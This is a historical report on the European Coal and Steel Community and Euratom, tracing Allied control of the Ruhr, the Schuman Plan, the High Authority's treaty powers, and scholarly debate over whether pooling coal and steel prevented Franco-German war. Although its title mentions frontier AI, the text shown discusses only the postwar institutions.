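# The European Coal and Steel Community and Euratom: pooling war industries among former enemies, and whether it could work for frontier AI

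## The Ruhr problem and the French offer of 1950

The European Coal and Steel Community placed the coal and steel industries of six West European states under common rules and a common executive from 1952 to 2002. Its founders were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, usually known as the Six. In 1958 the same states added the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom.

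In this report, pooling means placing an industry of several states under common rules and a common authority. Pooling need not change ownership, and in the coal and steel case the owners kept their mines and mills. An authority is supranational if it can make decisions that bind member states or their firms without each government's consent.

France proposed the coal and steel pool in May 1950, five years after the end of the Second World War. Since 1919, French governments had been asking what to do about the Ruhr, and the proposal grew out of that question.

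### Coal, coke and steel

Guns, shells, warships and railway track required huge quantities of steel in both world wars, and by 1939 tanks did too. Steel is made from iron, and smelting iron ore on a large scale required coke, the hard carbon left after coal is baked without air. Only some coals make good coke. Coal also fueled the locomotives that moved troops and the power stations that supplied arms factories, and during the Second World War German plants turned it into motor fuel.

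French officials had this chain in mind in 1945 when they listed the German plants they wanted to seize or destroy. The *French memorandum on future economic and financial arrangements for the Ruhr* (1945), published by the Luxembourg archive CVCE, names works making heavy forgings, rolling mills for armour plate, artillery shops, aircraft-engine factories, the electric furnaces that made high-grade steel for weapons, and all production of synthetic petrol.

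Much of this industry stood in the Ruhr, a coal basin around the river of that name, mostly just east of the Rhine. *The Ruhr*, a short U.S. State Department briefing paper for the Potsdam conference of 1945, where the victors discussed Germany's future, gives the basic figures. The district covered about 3,000 square miles and held 6.8 million people. It produced about 70 percent of Germany's coal and the same share of its iron and crude steel. Its coal lay near the surface and coked very well. In 1937 only the United States and the Soviet Union made more steel than the Ruhr.

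Germany's neighbours also needed Ruhr coal. By the French officials' figures, the Ruhr mined about 100 million tonnes of coal in 1937 and exported 40 million. Two thirds of the exports went to Western countries, and France took 12 to 15 million tonnes. Lorraine, in eastern France, had plenty of iron ore but too little coking coal. Before 1914, when Germany held most of Lorraine's ore field, Ruhr coal and Lorraine ore had formed a single system. The American Institute of Economics (1925) reckoned that this system had supplied most of the coal, iron and steel used in continental Europe, and that the peace settlement after the First World War had broken it up.

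Nobody could simply shut the Ruhr down. State Department officials described the choice as weighing Germany's war potential against what the district could contribute to Europe's reconstruction. Between 1945 and 1950, France and its allies kept reaching different answers.

### What France tried after 1945

France first wanted to take the Ruhr away from Germany. An international government would run the territory, with its own currency and customs border, and consortia of the Allied states would own its heavy industry. French officials said openly that their motive was security. Germany had already lost land in the east, and they expected the Saar, a smaller coal district on the French border, to join the French customs area. They calculated that if Germany lost the Ruhr as well, it would be without more than 95 percent of the coal and 80 percent of the steel available to it before the war.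 They conceded that one could show, with figures, that the plan made little economic sense.

Britain and the United States refused the French demand to separate the Ruhr from Germany. The Ruhr lay in the British occupation zone. French and Belgian troops had occupied it in 1923 to collect reparations, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, believed that occupation had fed German inflation, weakened the young republic and helped prepare the way for Hitler. American officials opposed separation in any form. France gave up the demand during 1947.

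A second method was to cap German output. In March 1946 the four occupying powers limited steel production in all of Germany to 5.8 million tonnes a year, which Time put at about a quarter of the prewar level. The limit suited France, whose officials had thought 6 million tonnes enough, with a reserve of 2 million. In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised it to 10.7 million tonnes for their two zones alone. They argued in GHDI's *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), a text in an online collection of German historical documents, that under the old limit the area could not support itself and Germany could not contribute to Europe's recovery. French delegates objected at talks in London that month and asked for a larger share of Ruhr coke. According to the communiqué, GHDI's *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in their Zones* (1947),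 the British and Americans agreed to discuss the coke but told the French that they would publish the plan the next day regardless.

In the Saar, France got more of what it wanted. From 1947 the territory had its own government and formed a customs, economic and monetary union with France, under a French high commissioner, as CVCE's *The Saar question* describes. In March 1950 new agreements with the Saar government gave France the right to run the coal mines for fifty years. The mines had belonged to the German state before the war. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and most other West German leaders protested the agreements bitterly, as Time's *The Saar Again* reported.

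The most elaborate control was the International Authority for the Ruhr, which six governments (the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) created in London on 28 April 1949. Under its founding text, CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority divided the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export by setting minimum amounts that Germany had to make available abroad. It could demand production reports, question witnesses, and examine company records and installations. It could also order Germany to change prices, transport rates or tariffs that kept other countries from Ruhr supplies.

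France, Britain, the United States and Germany had three votes each in its council, and the three smaller countries had one each. Eight of the fifteen votes decided most questions. France could not pass an ordinary decision alone, and it could not block one alone because the British, American and German votes came to nine. Germany was in a weaker position still, because the occupation authorities cast its votes until they judged that a German government had taken on its obligations. The other members could also declare that government in default without giving it a vote.

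The Authority did far less than its charter allowed. It fixed the quantity of coal for export but never allocated steel, because buyers had no trouble getting it.

### Why the controls were failing by early 1950

All of this depended on the occupation, which was ending. While it lasted, the Authority passed its decisions to the Allied officials in Germany, who enforced them. Afterwards the German government would have to carry them out. If it refused, the agreement let the other members recommend measures, which they would apply under a peace settlement or some other treaty. No peace settlement existed, and none was in sight because Germany was divided between the Soviet Union and the West.

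West Germany became a state in 1949, but its sovereignty was limited. An Allied High Commission of the three Western powers could veto much of what it did. Adenauer set out to gain more sovereignty by making the country a trusted member of the West. The Western powers expected West Germany's sovereignty to grow, and in April 1949 their foreign ministers had described many of their own direct powers as "self-liquidating" (GHDI, *Decisions of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers*, 1949).

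Adenauer made his first large gain that November. In GHDI's *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949), the High Commission stopped dismantling seven steelworks, including the August Thyssen works in Duisburg, and eleven synthetic oil and rubber plants. In return, West Germany promised to stay disarmed and to apply to join the Ruhr Authority, where it would now have a vote. Its steel production remained capped at 11.1 million tonnes a year.

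Even that ceiling looked temporary, because the Cold War had made German industry valuable to the West, above all to the United States. West Germany was already asking to make 14 million tonnes of steel. In *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)*, Monnet (1950), the civil servant who ran France's reconstruction plan, predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and in the end "we will give in". He expected cheap German steel, French demands for protection and a return of the prewar cartels to follow.

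The forecast about the ceiling proved correct. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and the Western states began to rearm. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement concerning Industrial Controls* (1951) records that in April 1951 the three powers formally kept the limit of 11.1 million tonnes but committed to allowing steel production above it wherever this would help the defence effort.

The controls also caused political problems because they applied to Germany alone. Karl Arnold, who headed the government of the German state that contains the Ruhr, had been willing to accept the Authority if the other coal and steel districts of Western Europe came under the same control. The London agreement did not extend control to those districts. France was left with weakening powers that caused resentment for as long as they lasted.

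### The offer of 9 May 1950

Monnet drafted a proposed solution at the end of April and sent it to Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, who read it over a weekend and adopted it. The Allies were due to meet in London on 10 May to discuss Germany's future and an increase in its production, and Schuman had no position to present, according to the European Parliament's history of Monnet's role. Schuman's circle kept the plan secret from the public and from most of the French government. Adenauer heard of it on 8 May or on the morning of the 9th, depending on the source.

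Schuman announced the offer on 9 May at the foreign ministry in Paris. He proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries (the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* gives the full text). Governments would appoint independent people to this body, and its decisions would bind the member states. Coal and steel would move between member countries free of customs duty and sell on the same terms in all of them. The declared aim was to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

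The French offer was new in that France put its own mines and mills under the same authority as Germany's. For Adenauer, this meant replacing control of Germany by others with control in which Germany had a proper share, and Monnet had counted on that. In a second paper of 3 May, *Problems arising from the establishment of an International High Authority*, Monnet (1950) argued that the Allied controls could stay in place at first and that the High Authority would gradually make them unnecessary. He also thought it was the only body of the kind that the Germans would accept.

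Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Italy joined the negotiations, which ran from June 1950 to April 1951, but Britain did not. Bevin was annoyed at first, and the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950) shows that he complained to Schuman on 11 May about the form and timing of the announcement. The French government invited Britain to take part later that month, but Britain refused, mainly because it would not accept a limit on national sovereignty as the starting point of the talks. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, objected to handing the economy to an authority that was "utterly undemocratic" and answered to nobody. Monnet had predicted in the first paper that Britain would concede nothing that loosened its ties with the Commonwealth or committed it to Europe further than the United States was committed.

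The plan had opponents among the Six as well. Kurt Schumacher, who led West Germany's Social Democrats, thought it would make German reunification harder to achieve. Charles de Gaulle, then out of office, dismissed it as a sham pool that the French government was too weak to dominate. All six parliaments nonetheless approved the treaty by large majorities.

### Institutions and dates

The treaty set up four main institutions:

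- The High Authority was the executive, with nine members who swore to serve the Community as a whole and not their own countries.
- The Council brought together one minister from each government, and existed because the three smallest states wanted a counterweight to the High Authority and to their larger neighbours.
- The Assembly consisted of members of the national parliaments, who debated the High Authority's annual report and could force it to resign by a two-thirds vote.
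- The Court of Justice heard appeals against the High Authority's decisions.

Monnet became the High Authority's first president in August 1952. Euratom later adopted a similar structure, with a Commission in place of the High Authority, and shared the Assembly and the Court with the Coal and Steel Community from the start.

The main dates are these:

- **18 April 1951:** The Six sign the coal and steel treaty in Paris.
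- **23 July 1952:** The treaty comes into force. The Ruhr Authority, whose members had agreed to wind it up, holds its last meeting the following February.
- **1953:** The common market opens, in February for coal, iron ore and scrap, and in May for steel.
- **1 January 1958:** The Euratom treaty comes into force, together with the treaty founding the European Economic Community, a general customs union of the Six.
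- **1 July 1967:** The executives of the three Communities merge into one Commission, the present European Commission.
- **23 July 2002:** The coal and steel treaty expires, fifty years after it took effect.

The Euratom treaty has no expiry date and is still in force.

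## The case that shared control of coal and steel makes war impractical

Schuman announced that war between France and Germany would become "materially impossible", but barely explained how. Most of the explanation comes from his private remarks, Monnet's papers and memoirs, and Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the Community's first years and based a theory on them.

Between them, Schuman and Monnet described four ways a coal and steel pool could lead to peace. The first is denial, which leaves a state unable to arm on its own. The second is early warning, which lets other states see preparations for war in time to respond. The third is interdependence, which creates ties that would hurt both sides if broken. The fourth and slowest is a change of interests and loyalties, until the people who would have to fight no longer see the other country as a rival. Schuman and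 Monnet did not distinguish between these routes as they moved from one to another, but each needs different powers, and a pool could succeed at one and fail at another.

### Four routes in the Declaration

Schuman (1950), in *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, wrote that "solidarity in production" would make it plain that war between France and Germany had become "materially impossible." He proposed no ceiling on steel and no ban on making weapons. He promised modern plants, higher output and joint development of exports, which would leave both countries with more steel than before. His plan could deprive one country of the steel to fight the other only indirectly. Once coal and steel crossed borders freely, production would move to wherever it was cheapest, and after some years neither country might have a complete industry of its own.

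French planners expected production to move. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, Acheson (1950), the US secretary of state, passed on to Washington what American diplomats had learned from Monnet's staff. Monnet acknowledged that on equal terms Lorraine's heavy steel industry would tend to become dominant, though German steelmakers could still expand. His deputy, Étienne Hirsch, thought France might have to cut its coal capacity by as much as 20 percent. France would then need more German coal, and German factories would buy more French steel.

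The same telegram makes it hard to believe that the planners were counting on the pool to make rearmament impossible. A senior member of Monnet's group told the Americans that if France had to produce more arms, the pool would help it do so efficiently, as part of a common effort. Speaking personally, the official added that the plan was supposed to end French fear of German aggression, and that France would then have no grounds for opposing German rearmament.

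The clearest statement of the early-warning argument comes from Chancellor Adenauer's memoirs, in a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Schuman Plan*. Adenauer describes a handwritten letter in which Schuman said that the French feared an attack once Germany had recovered, and that Germans might have similar fears. Schuman wrote that rearmament always showed first in rising production of coal, iron and steel, so a common organisation would let each country detect the first signs. This would have "an extraordinarily calming effect in France".

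This argument rests on Adenauer's memory. In *Letter from Robert Schuman to Konrad Adenauer*, dated 7 May, Schuman (1950) explained the plan and asked for secrecy but did not mention rearmament. Adenauer recalled receiving two letters, so he may have been remembering the other one. The Declaration comes close to the idea only in Schuman's offer to let a United Nations representative report publicly on the pool twice a year, particularly on whether it was keeping to its objectives. The negotiators dropped that offer, and Article 93 of CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) only required the High Authority to keep the United Nations informed of its work.

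The Declaration gives more space to interdependence. Schuman expected equal access to coal and steel to produce a "fusion of interest". Monnet gave the geographical reason in *Uniting Men*, an extract from his memoirs. The coal and ore of France and Germany lay in one triangular area divided by borders. Neither country felt secure unless it controlled the whole area, so they fought over it, and each war settled the matter only until the loser was ready for revenge. A pool would weaken the motive for war, because each country would lose supplies and customers if they broke with each other, and conquest would bring little that it could not already buy.

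The text repeatedly expresses the hope that loyalties would change. Schuman called the pool a first step towards a European federation, and the "leaven" from which a deeper community might grow. The first draft, which Monnet wrote with Hirsch and the lawyer Paul Reuter on 16 April, was blunter. It described the aim as a breach in national sovereignty "narrow enough to secure consent, but deep enough to open the way" to unity. Later drafts omit that sentence. The Robert Schuman Foundation (2011) still reads the plan this way, with common interests leading to gradual political integration, which in turn makes peace possible.

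The routes also work at different speeds. Early warning could begin as soon as firms sent in their figures. Interdependence would take years, because mines and mills change slowly, and loyalties would take even longer to shift. In 1952 the French could count on early warning at most.

### Why Monnet wanted the same rules for both countries

As the Allied controls broke down, Monnet concluded in the discussion paper of 3 May 1950 that the German problem could not be solved on its existing terms and that those terms had to be changed. Reunification would need an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody could imagine. Bringing West Germany into the Western camp as things stood would make its people appear to accept the division of their country, and would raise the question of arming them.

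In Monnet's later account, German resentment of indefinite Allied control and French dread of an uncontrolled Germany blocked any progress. Every attempt to hold Germany down had failed because it depended on the rights of conquest and on temporary superiority. Countries that impose such control have to stay stronger and stay interested for decades, and the controlled country can wait until they weaken or lose interest.

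Both governments have a reason to maintain joint control, because France would keep a say over the Ruhr after the occupation ended and West Germany would gain a say over the mills of Lorraine. At the London meeting of 11 May, Schuman gave the impasse over control of the Ruhr as one reason for acting so suddenly, according to the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman*.

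Equal rules also had a business purpose. They would spare France the retreat into protectionism and cartels that Monnet had forecast. Monnet also feared that West Germany would otherwise look to the East for markets and then for political friends. He wanted French and German firms to start from the same point so that both could expand without either dominating.

The negotiators wrote much of this equality into the treaty. France, West Germany and Italy each had 18 seats in the Assembly, with the Saar's delegates counted among the French. No country could have more than two of the nine members of the High Authority (Article 9). In the Council, a proposal that needed the ministers' agreement normally passed with four of the six votes, including at least one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value (Article 28). Only West Germany and France produced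 that much, so the other four governments could not overrule them both, though either could be outvoted alone.

Monnet's papers say less about a German attack on France than the Declaration suggests. In the spring of 1950, he feared a war between the Soviet Union and the West over Germany, not one started by Germany. The discussion paper opens with the Cold War, which Monnet thought had made everyone focus on a coming clash, and presents the pool as a dramatic act that would give people something else to hope for. This does not refute the argument about Franco-German war, but it means Monnet could have been content with the plan even if coal and steel returns had never revealed any secret rearmament.

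### The High Authority's powers in the treaty

Pierre Pescatore, a former judge at the Coal and Steel Community's court, called the Community genuinely supranational in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* (2002). Its High Authority acted by majority vote. Under Article 14 it could issue decisions, which were binding in every detail; recommendations, which set a binding aim but left the method open; and opinions, which were not binding.

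The table sets out the powers that bear on whether a member could prepare for war.

| Article | What the High Authority could do | Whose agreement it needed | Maximum penalty for a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Demand information from firms and check it | Nobody's | 1 percent of annual turnover, plus 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of violation |
| 49–50 | Put a levy on coal and steel production | Nobody's up to 1 percent of average value; two thirds of the Council above that | Surcharge of 5 percent for each quarter's delay |
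| 54 | Demand investment plans in advance and give an opinion on them | Nobody's | The sum wrongly spent, if the plan relied on forbidden aid |
| 58 | Set production quotas in a manifest crisis | The Council's, by majority | The value of the excess output |
| 59 | Ration coal and steel in a serious shortage | The whole Council's; if the ministers could not agree, the High Authority rationed by itself | Twice the value of goods not delivered or diverted |
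| 60–64 | Make firms publish prices, forbid discrimination between buyers, fix price limits | Nobody's, though it usually had to consult the Council | Twice the value of the irregular sales, doubled for a second offence |
| 65 | Forbid cartels | Nobody's | Normally twice the turnover on the products concerned |
| 66 | Approve mergers and break up illegal ones | Nobody's | 15 percent of the value of the assets |
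| 88 | Find a member state in breach and penalise it | Two thirds of the Council for penalties | Applies to states |

The High Authority's powers to obtain information were strong for their time. Under Article 86, its inspectors had the same rights on a member's territory as that country's own tax officials. The levy also gave it an income that no government could withhold by refusing an annual contribution. The High Authority could borrow as well, but only to lend the money to others.

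The High Authority had much less control over investment than its formal powers suggest. It could ask to see a firm's plans for a new rolling mill and publish an adverse opinion, but the firm could ignore that opinion. It became binding only if the project depended on subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty forbade, and even then the firm could go ahead with its own money.

Of the Community's powers, the power to limit production most resembles the old ceiling on German steel, but it was designed for a different purpose. Article 58 allowed production quotas only after a formal finding of oversupply, called a manifest crisis, and only "in case of a decline in demand". A country that is arming buys more steel, so quotas would be unavailable just when a worried neighbour wanted them.

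Rationing under Article 59 supports the case better, since rapid rearmament could cause a shortage. If the ministers could not agree on priorities, the High Authority divided coal and steel among the member states according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where they were produced. West Germany could not lawfully keep Ruhr coal for itself merely because the mines were German. But each national government carried out the allocation within its own country, so it had considerable room to favour its weapons factories.

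Article 83 left ownership alone, so a government could nationalise every mine and mill in the country without breaking the treaty. Article 80 limited the High Authority's jurisdiction to coal and steel producers and, for the rules on cartels and mergers, dealers. The Authority therefore had no control over arms makers, such as a tank factory that bought steel from a mill covered by the treaty.

The High Authority also had no police, soldiers or bailiffs. Each country enforced the High Authority's fines through its own legal procedures, after an official under one of its ministers had certified the decision as authentic (Article 92). This was sensible for ordinary commercial disputes, but if a government had decided to break the rules, the High Authority would have had to rely on that same government for enforcement.

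### A government that arms in secret

Suppose that in 1955 one of the Six secretly decides to build up its army. It makes 20 million tonnes of steel a year, roughly what West Germany made at the time, and wants 2,000 tanks weighing 50 tonnes each, or 100,000 tonnes in total. Even if the factories lose half the steel as scrap, the tanks require only 200,000 tonnes, or 1 percent of a year's production. Higher demand for steel for cars or bridges could hide that in the totals. Schuman's idea that rearmament shows first in steel output works for a country preparing for a long war, which has shells, ships and railways to build, but much less well for a country building a limited force.

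The kind of steel would reveal more than the quantity. Few mills can roll armour plate or make very large forgings, which is why French officials had put such plants on their list in 1945. If the government needs a new mill, the High Authority can ask for the plans under Article 54 before construction starts. If existing mills can do the work, inspectors can ask for production figures and order books under Article 47. Secret subsidies or cheap steel for the arms factories would show up as differences between published and actual prices. The government is also supposed to report any measure that noticeably affects competition in coal and steel (Article 67), and any planned trade agreement covering coal, steel or the raw materials and special equipment needed to make them (Article 75).

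The High Authority's oversight has gaps at each point. It may collect only the information it needs for its mission, which Article 2 defines as growth, jobs and living standards, so a firm could ask the Court to rule that information about its armour customers falls outside that mission. Inspectors must notify the host government before they visit. They can trace a steel plate until it leaves the steelworks, but have no right to enter the factory that cuts it up. A firm that lies risks a fine of 1 percent of its coal and steel turnover, which a government bent on rearmament would willingly reimburse.

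Even an inspector who found the order might have trouble raising the alarm. Article 47 forbids the High Authority to reveal business secrets, including information about firms' commercial relations, so officials in Luxembourg could know who was buying armour plate and be legally unable to tell the French defence ministry. But with staff from six countries, the secret would probably soon leak. A historian who worked in Luxembourg in 1956–57 recalled in VQR that the High Authority's papers were unclassified and that its officials talked readily.

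Even if the partners discover the tank programme, the High Authority cannot stop it. The treaty contains no rule against making weapons or selling steel to people who make them, so mills that charge the published price and take no subsidy have done nothing wrong. The High Authority can block outside finance for a subsidised mill, which might delay the programme by some months, and it can ration steel if there is a shortage.

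Now the government stops hiding what it is doing. It puts guards at the mills, sends the inspectors home and orders the managers to take instructions from the defence ministry. This clearly breaches Article 86, which requires members to carry out the High Authority's decisions. The High Authority hears the government's side, records the breach and sets a deadline for compliance. The government has two months to appeal to the Court. If it loses, or lets the deadline pass, the High Authority can ask the Council to approve penalties, which need four of the six votes. Article 88 does not take away the accused government's vote, so four of the other five have to agree. The penalties can stop payments due to the offender and restrict trade with it in coal and steel. If they fail, the High Authority "will lay the matter before the Council", and the procedure ends there, after the government has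 been running the mills for months.

So the legal powers would reveal a large programme, delay it slightly and do almost nothing to stop a seizure. A defender of the pool can accept this and still think the pool makes war impractical.

The defence is that the French government would not wait for the Court if another member threw out the inspectors. The expulsion would be a far clearer warning than any table of steel production. Before the war, a government could refuse foreigners access to its mills without seeming suspicious, but in a pool where everyone reports, refusal is itself alarming. The other governments could then arm, call on allies and move troops without needing authority from the coal and steel treaty.

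The seized plants would also be worth less than they looked. Mills in Lorraine needed coke from outside, Ruhr mills used imported ore, and both sold to customers across the border. A government that broke away would have to rely on its stocks and whatever it could buy elsewhere, while its own steel firms and miners lost their markets. The more production moved to where it was cheapest, the more each country would lose by leaving. Defenders of the Community argue that a government that foresaw these losses would never seize the plants.

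Losing the other members' coal and ore would be a serious obstacle to a long war. For a short one, stockpiles might be enough, and the victor would gain the neighbour's ore. Governments also kept control of most trade with the rest of the world (Article 71), so a breakaway member could buy ore from Sweden or coal from the United States, if those countries would sell. An embargo would also hurt the countries imposing it, since France, for example, could hardly do without Ruhr coke for long.

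France and Germany had also traded with each other before. In 1937 France was taking millions of tonnes of Ruhr coal a year, and two years later the two countries were at war. Defenders can reply that national governments could cut off this trade or use it as a weapon, whereas the treaty gave buyers in every member country equal access to supplies. That difference is real, but the rule held only as long as governments obeyed it, so defenders still have to explain why governments would keep obeying.

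### Haas and the spread of integration

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas studied how parties, trade unions, employers and officials in the six member states responded to the coal and steel pool. He focused on whether people with interests in coal and steel would begin to look to the new institutions for what they wanted, and so acquire a stake in keeping them. He paid little attention to whether an army could get enough steel.

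The theory begins with the fact that industries depend on one another. A common market in coal does not work properly if railways charge more for coal that crosses a border, or if one government taxes its mines heavily and another subsidises them. The treaty therefore includes rules on transport rates (Article 70), on wages used as a means of competition (Article 68) and on skilled workers' right to take jobs in other member countries (Article 69). It leaves most of transport and wage policy to national governments, and every gap between their rules and the common ones gives somebody a reason to complain.

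Haas expected these complaints to push integration into other sectors, a process that became known as spillover. A steel firm that loses sales because of foreign rail rates asks for common transport rules. A union whose members' wages are under pressure from across the border joins with unions there. Each group finds that the new centre makes decisions that affect it, so it organises to influence that centre. Officials there have reason to encourage this, since they gain authority and can put together bargains that no single government could. These groups could start with the treaty's Consultative Committee, which had between thirty and fifty-one members, divided equally among producers, workers, and consumers and dealers (Article 18).

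Haas thought that integration could begin without a shared commitment to European unity. German industrialists could support the pool to end Allied controls, and French ones to get coke. He expected loyalty to the common institutions to develop as people came to rely on them for results. Eventually, groups in France and West Germany would settle their differences through those institutions, and war would no longer be a means of doing so.

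Monnet's staff had predicted much the same before the negotiations began. According to Acheson's telegram, they called the pool a "threshold" and expected its effects to quickly force further steps, especially lower trade barriers and closer alignment of national policies. They admitted that they had not thought the later steps through.

Haas's prediction that integration will spread is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the spread will come later. Some outcomes would still count against it. Integration might stay within coal and steel, or spread because governments want it for reasons unrelated to pressure from firms and unions. In a slump, when the common rules hurt, those firms and unions might turn to their own governments for help. One determined national leader might be able to halt the process, with consequences the country was willing to accept. The outcome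 that matters most for the argument about war is integration that spreads through the economy but not to the army.

The early record gives Haas's theory mixed support. The Six created a general common market in 1958, which is the sort of spread he had in mind. Pescatore, who took part in the negotiations, recalled that the coal and steel treaty was the natural model and that its staff and four years of experience were a great help. But he also recalled that the High Authority kept its distance from the talks and feared for its own privileges, when on Haas's theory it should have been pushing them along. Although the new market covered far more of the economy, the governments gave its Commission less power than the High Authority, refusing it the general duty to see that the treaty's aims were achieved.

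In the 1960s the French president, de Gaulle, blocked moves towards more supranational decision-making, and Haas conceded that the theory had not allowed for such a leader. Armies had already proved harder to integrate than coal and steel. The Six signed a treaty for a common European army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954, four years before Haas's book came out.

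## The case that the pool was a recovery bargain with little control

Haas published *The Uniting of Europe* when the High Authority was six years old. Later scholars could see what the Authority had done with its powers, and several concluded that it had controlled very little.

The American historian John Gillingham (1991), in *Coal, steel, and the rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955*, called the Community's early years "the success of a failure". The political scientists Karen Alter and David Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, examined all fifty years of the Community and judged it "mainly a paper tiger". Alan Milward, a British economic historian, argued that governments built common institutions chiefly to help their own countries recover. These writers do not form a school, and Gillingham, in *A Theoretical Vacuum*, dismisses Milward's general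 theory of integration as "fanciful". But their work all implies that if the High Authority hardly controlled coal and steel, its control cannot be what kept France and West Germany at peace.

### What the governments wanted

The historian Perry Anderson sets out Milward's argument in the London Review of Books. Defeat and occupation had shattered every state between the Pyrenees and the North Sea. The governments that took over needed the support of workers, farmers and small traders, and they won it by promising and delivering growth, jobs and welfare. They then found that sharing some powers with their neighbours helped them keep these promises, above all because the other five member countries wanted to sell to Germany. Milward agreed that containing Germany played a part, but he thought it was secondary and could have been done by other means. The security voters cared about was protection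 against a return of the hunger and unemployment of the 1930s.

The coal and steel negotiations fit this account well. Coal supplied nearly 70 percent of the fuel used in Western Europe in 1950, according to CVCE's *The Monnet Plan*, and governments worried about shortages. French plans for new steel mills depended on coke from the Ruhr. As Alter and Steinberg describe the talks, French producers fought for favourable access to German coal, while Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms demanded subsidies and time to build up their industries. Belgium and Italy won the right to keep some protection for five years. Monnet had hoped for a highly independent body to plan the two industries for all six countries. The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to check it, and no government showed much interest in the planning.

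Milward's argument is less convincing about why France made the offer. Anderson replies that containing Germany was a French priority well before anyone in Paris agreed on the commercial benefits of integration. France's demand in 1945 to separate the Ruhr from Germany for security reasons supports this. Anderson also points out that a customs union does not need an executive with its own powers or a court that can strike down national laws. If the governments had wanted only trade, they could have set up much simpler institutions.

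Alter and Steinberg combine the two views. They doubt that the Six would have discussed a common market in coal and steel without the fear of German dominance. Once the talks began, each government bargained for its own recovery, and the treaty was much less ambitious than Schuman's proposal. This seems the best reading, but it leaves open how much of the original purpose survived the bargaining.

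### A common market with few barriers to remove

When the common market opened in February 1953, the member states gave up tariffs and quotas on trade with one another, but in practice they had almost none. Alter and Steinberg call the step mainly symbolic.

The barriers that mattered were of other kinds, and most survived. The French government gave its steel firms cheap, state-guaranteed loans and kept controlling domestic steel prices, which the treaty did not allow. West Germany gave its firms special tax credits and easy borrowing terms. Italy used public investment, tariffs and subsidised scrap, and kept its exemptions after the five years ended. The High Authority removed openly discriminatory rules, such as separate prices for home and foreign buyers. It had much less success with railway charges, which continued to favour local producers, and it had no real power over exchange rates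 or state lending.

Even when the High Authority and the Court won, governments could take years to comply. In 1956 the Dutch Coal Association challenged a West German miners' bonus that gave German pits an advantage. The Court ruled against the bonus in 1961, but West Germany repealed it only in 1964, after much prodding. Eight years would have been too long for a government worried about a neighbour's rearmament to wait.

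National protection survived, which weakened one of the main ways pooling was supposed to lead to peace. French planners had expected the French and West German steel industries to grow dependent on each other, but governments spent heavily to prevent this. By Alter and Steinberg's figures, Italian steel output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961 and 12.7 million in 1965, although by the 1960s Italy could have imported the steel it needed for less. In 1966 French firms took 16.4 hours to make a ton of steel, against 12.7 in West Germany and 10 in Italy. A common market that worked as planned would have closed many French mills, but the French government kept them open with loans and subsidies.

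Haas thought the markets were nonetheless growing together, because more coal and steel was crossing borders. William Diebold, an American economist who studied the same years, found little evidence that the Community had changed the pattern of trade or production. Trade was growing quickly all over Western Europe in the 1950s, so an increase in coal and steel trade is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

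### Published prices and the Monnet margin

One of the High Authority's clearest powers was to make steel firms publish their prices and keep to them. If a mill in Lorraine published one price for everyone, a German customer could see that French customers were not paying less.

The system broke down within months. Maurice Lagrange (1954), an independent adviser to the judges of the Community's Court, known as an advocate general, explained why in *Opinion of Mr Lagrange*. A mild recession was pushing steel prices down, and producers feared that making the fall too visible would speed it up, so they left their price lists unchanged and quietly sold for less. Lagrange also thought it clear that the firms in each country had agreed on their list prices beforehand. The High Authority watched for eight months and punished nobody, either for ignoring the lists or for fixing the prices.

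In January 1954 the High Authority relaxed the rule. A firm now had to publish a new price list only if its actual prices differed from the old one by more than 2.5 percent on average over the previous sixty days. This tolerance became known as the Monnet margin. A mill with a list price of 100 francs could sell a thousand tonnes at 100 in one month and a thousand at 95 in the next without publishing a new list, because the average, 97.50, was within the margin. In exchange, firms had to report their average, highest and lowest departures from the list twice a month.

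The French and Italian governments and two Italian industry associations sued. On 21 December 1954 the Court of Justice (1954) annulled the margin. In the French case, *France v ECSC High Authority*, the judges held that the duty to publish prices "allows of no exception" and that the lists must come before any sale. They left the new reporting duty in place.

Haas saw the Monnet margin as a sign of flexibility, while Diebold took it as a sign that the High Authority could not make firms obey. Diebold's reading fits the order of events better, since the High Authority changed the rule after firms had broken it for months. It admitted in a 1954 report that breaking the price rules was more common than following them. The Court restored the strict rule but could not enforce it, and firms kept selling at prices that differed from their lists. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority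 was really held to the rules.

This also weakens the early-warning argument. An official trying to detect secretly subsidised steel on its way to an arms factory would have looked for mills selling below their published prices. But most mills were doing that for ordinary commercial reasons, so a low price was not much of a clue. The regular reports were more useful, and the High Authority still had the right to demand them after the judgment, though it was better at getting information from firms than at changing what they did.

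### The Ruhr firms break up and merge again

About a dozen groups made more than 90 percent of Germany's steel and mined 60 percent of its coal before the Allies intervened, according to the *Report by Albert Bureau on the demerging of the German steel industry* (1951). The largest was Vereinigte Stahlwerke, and others included Krupp, Mannesmann, Hoesch and Flick. Many people outside Germany blamed the groups' owners for helping Hitler. The French also feared the groups' commercial power, because a group that owned both mines and mills could keep the best coke for itself.

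The Allies began to break up the groups under occupation law. During the treaty negotiations, Monnet insisted that the German steel companies give up most of their coal mines, and he needed the help of John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, to achieve this. But Alter and Steinberg report that the Allies had loosened the break-up programme by 1952 and that it had ended by 1958.

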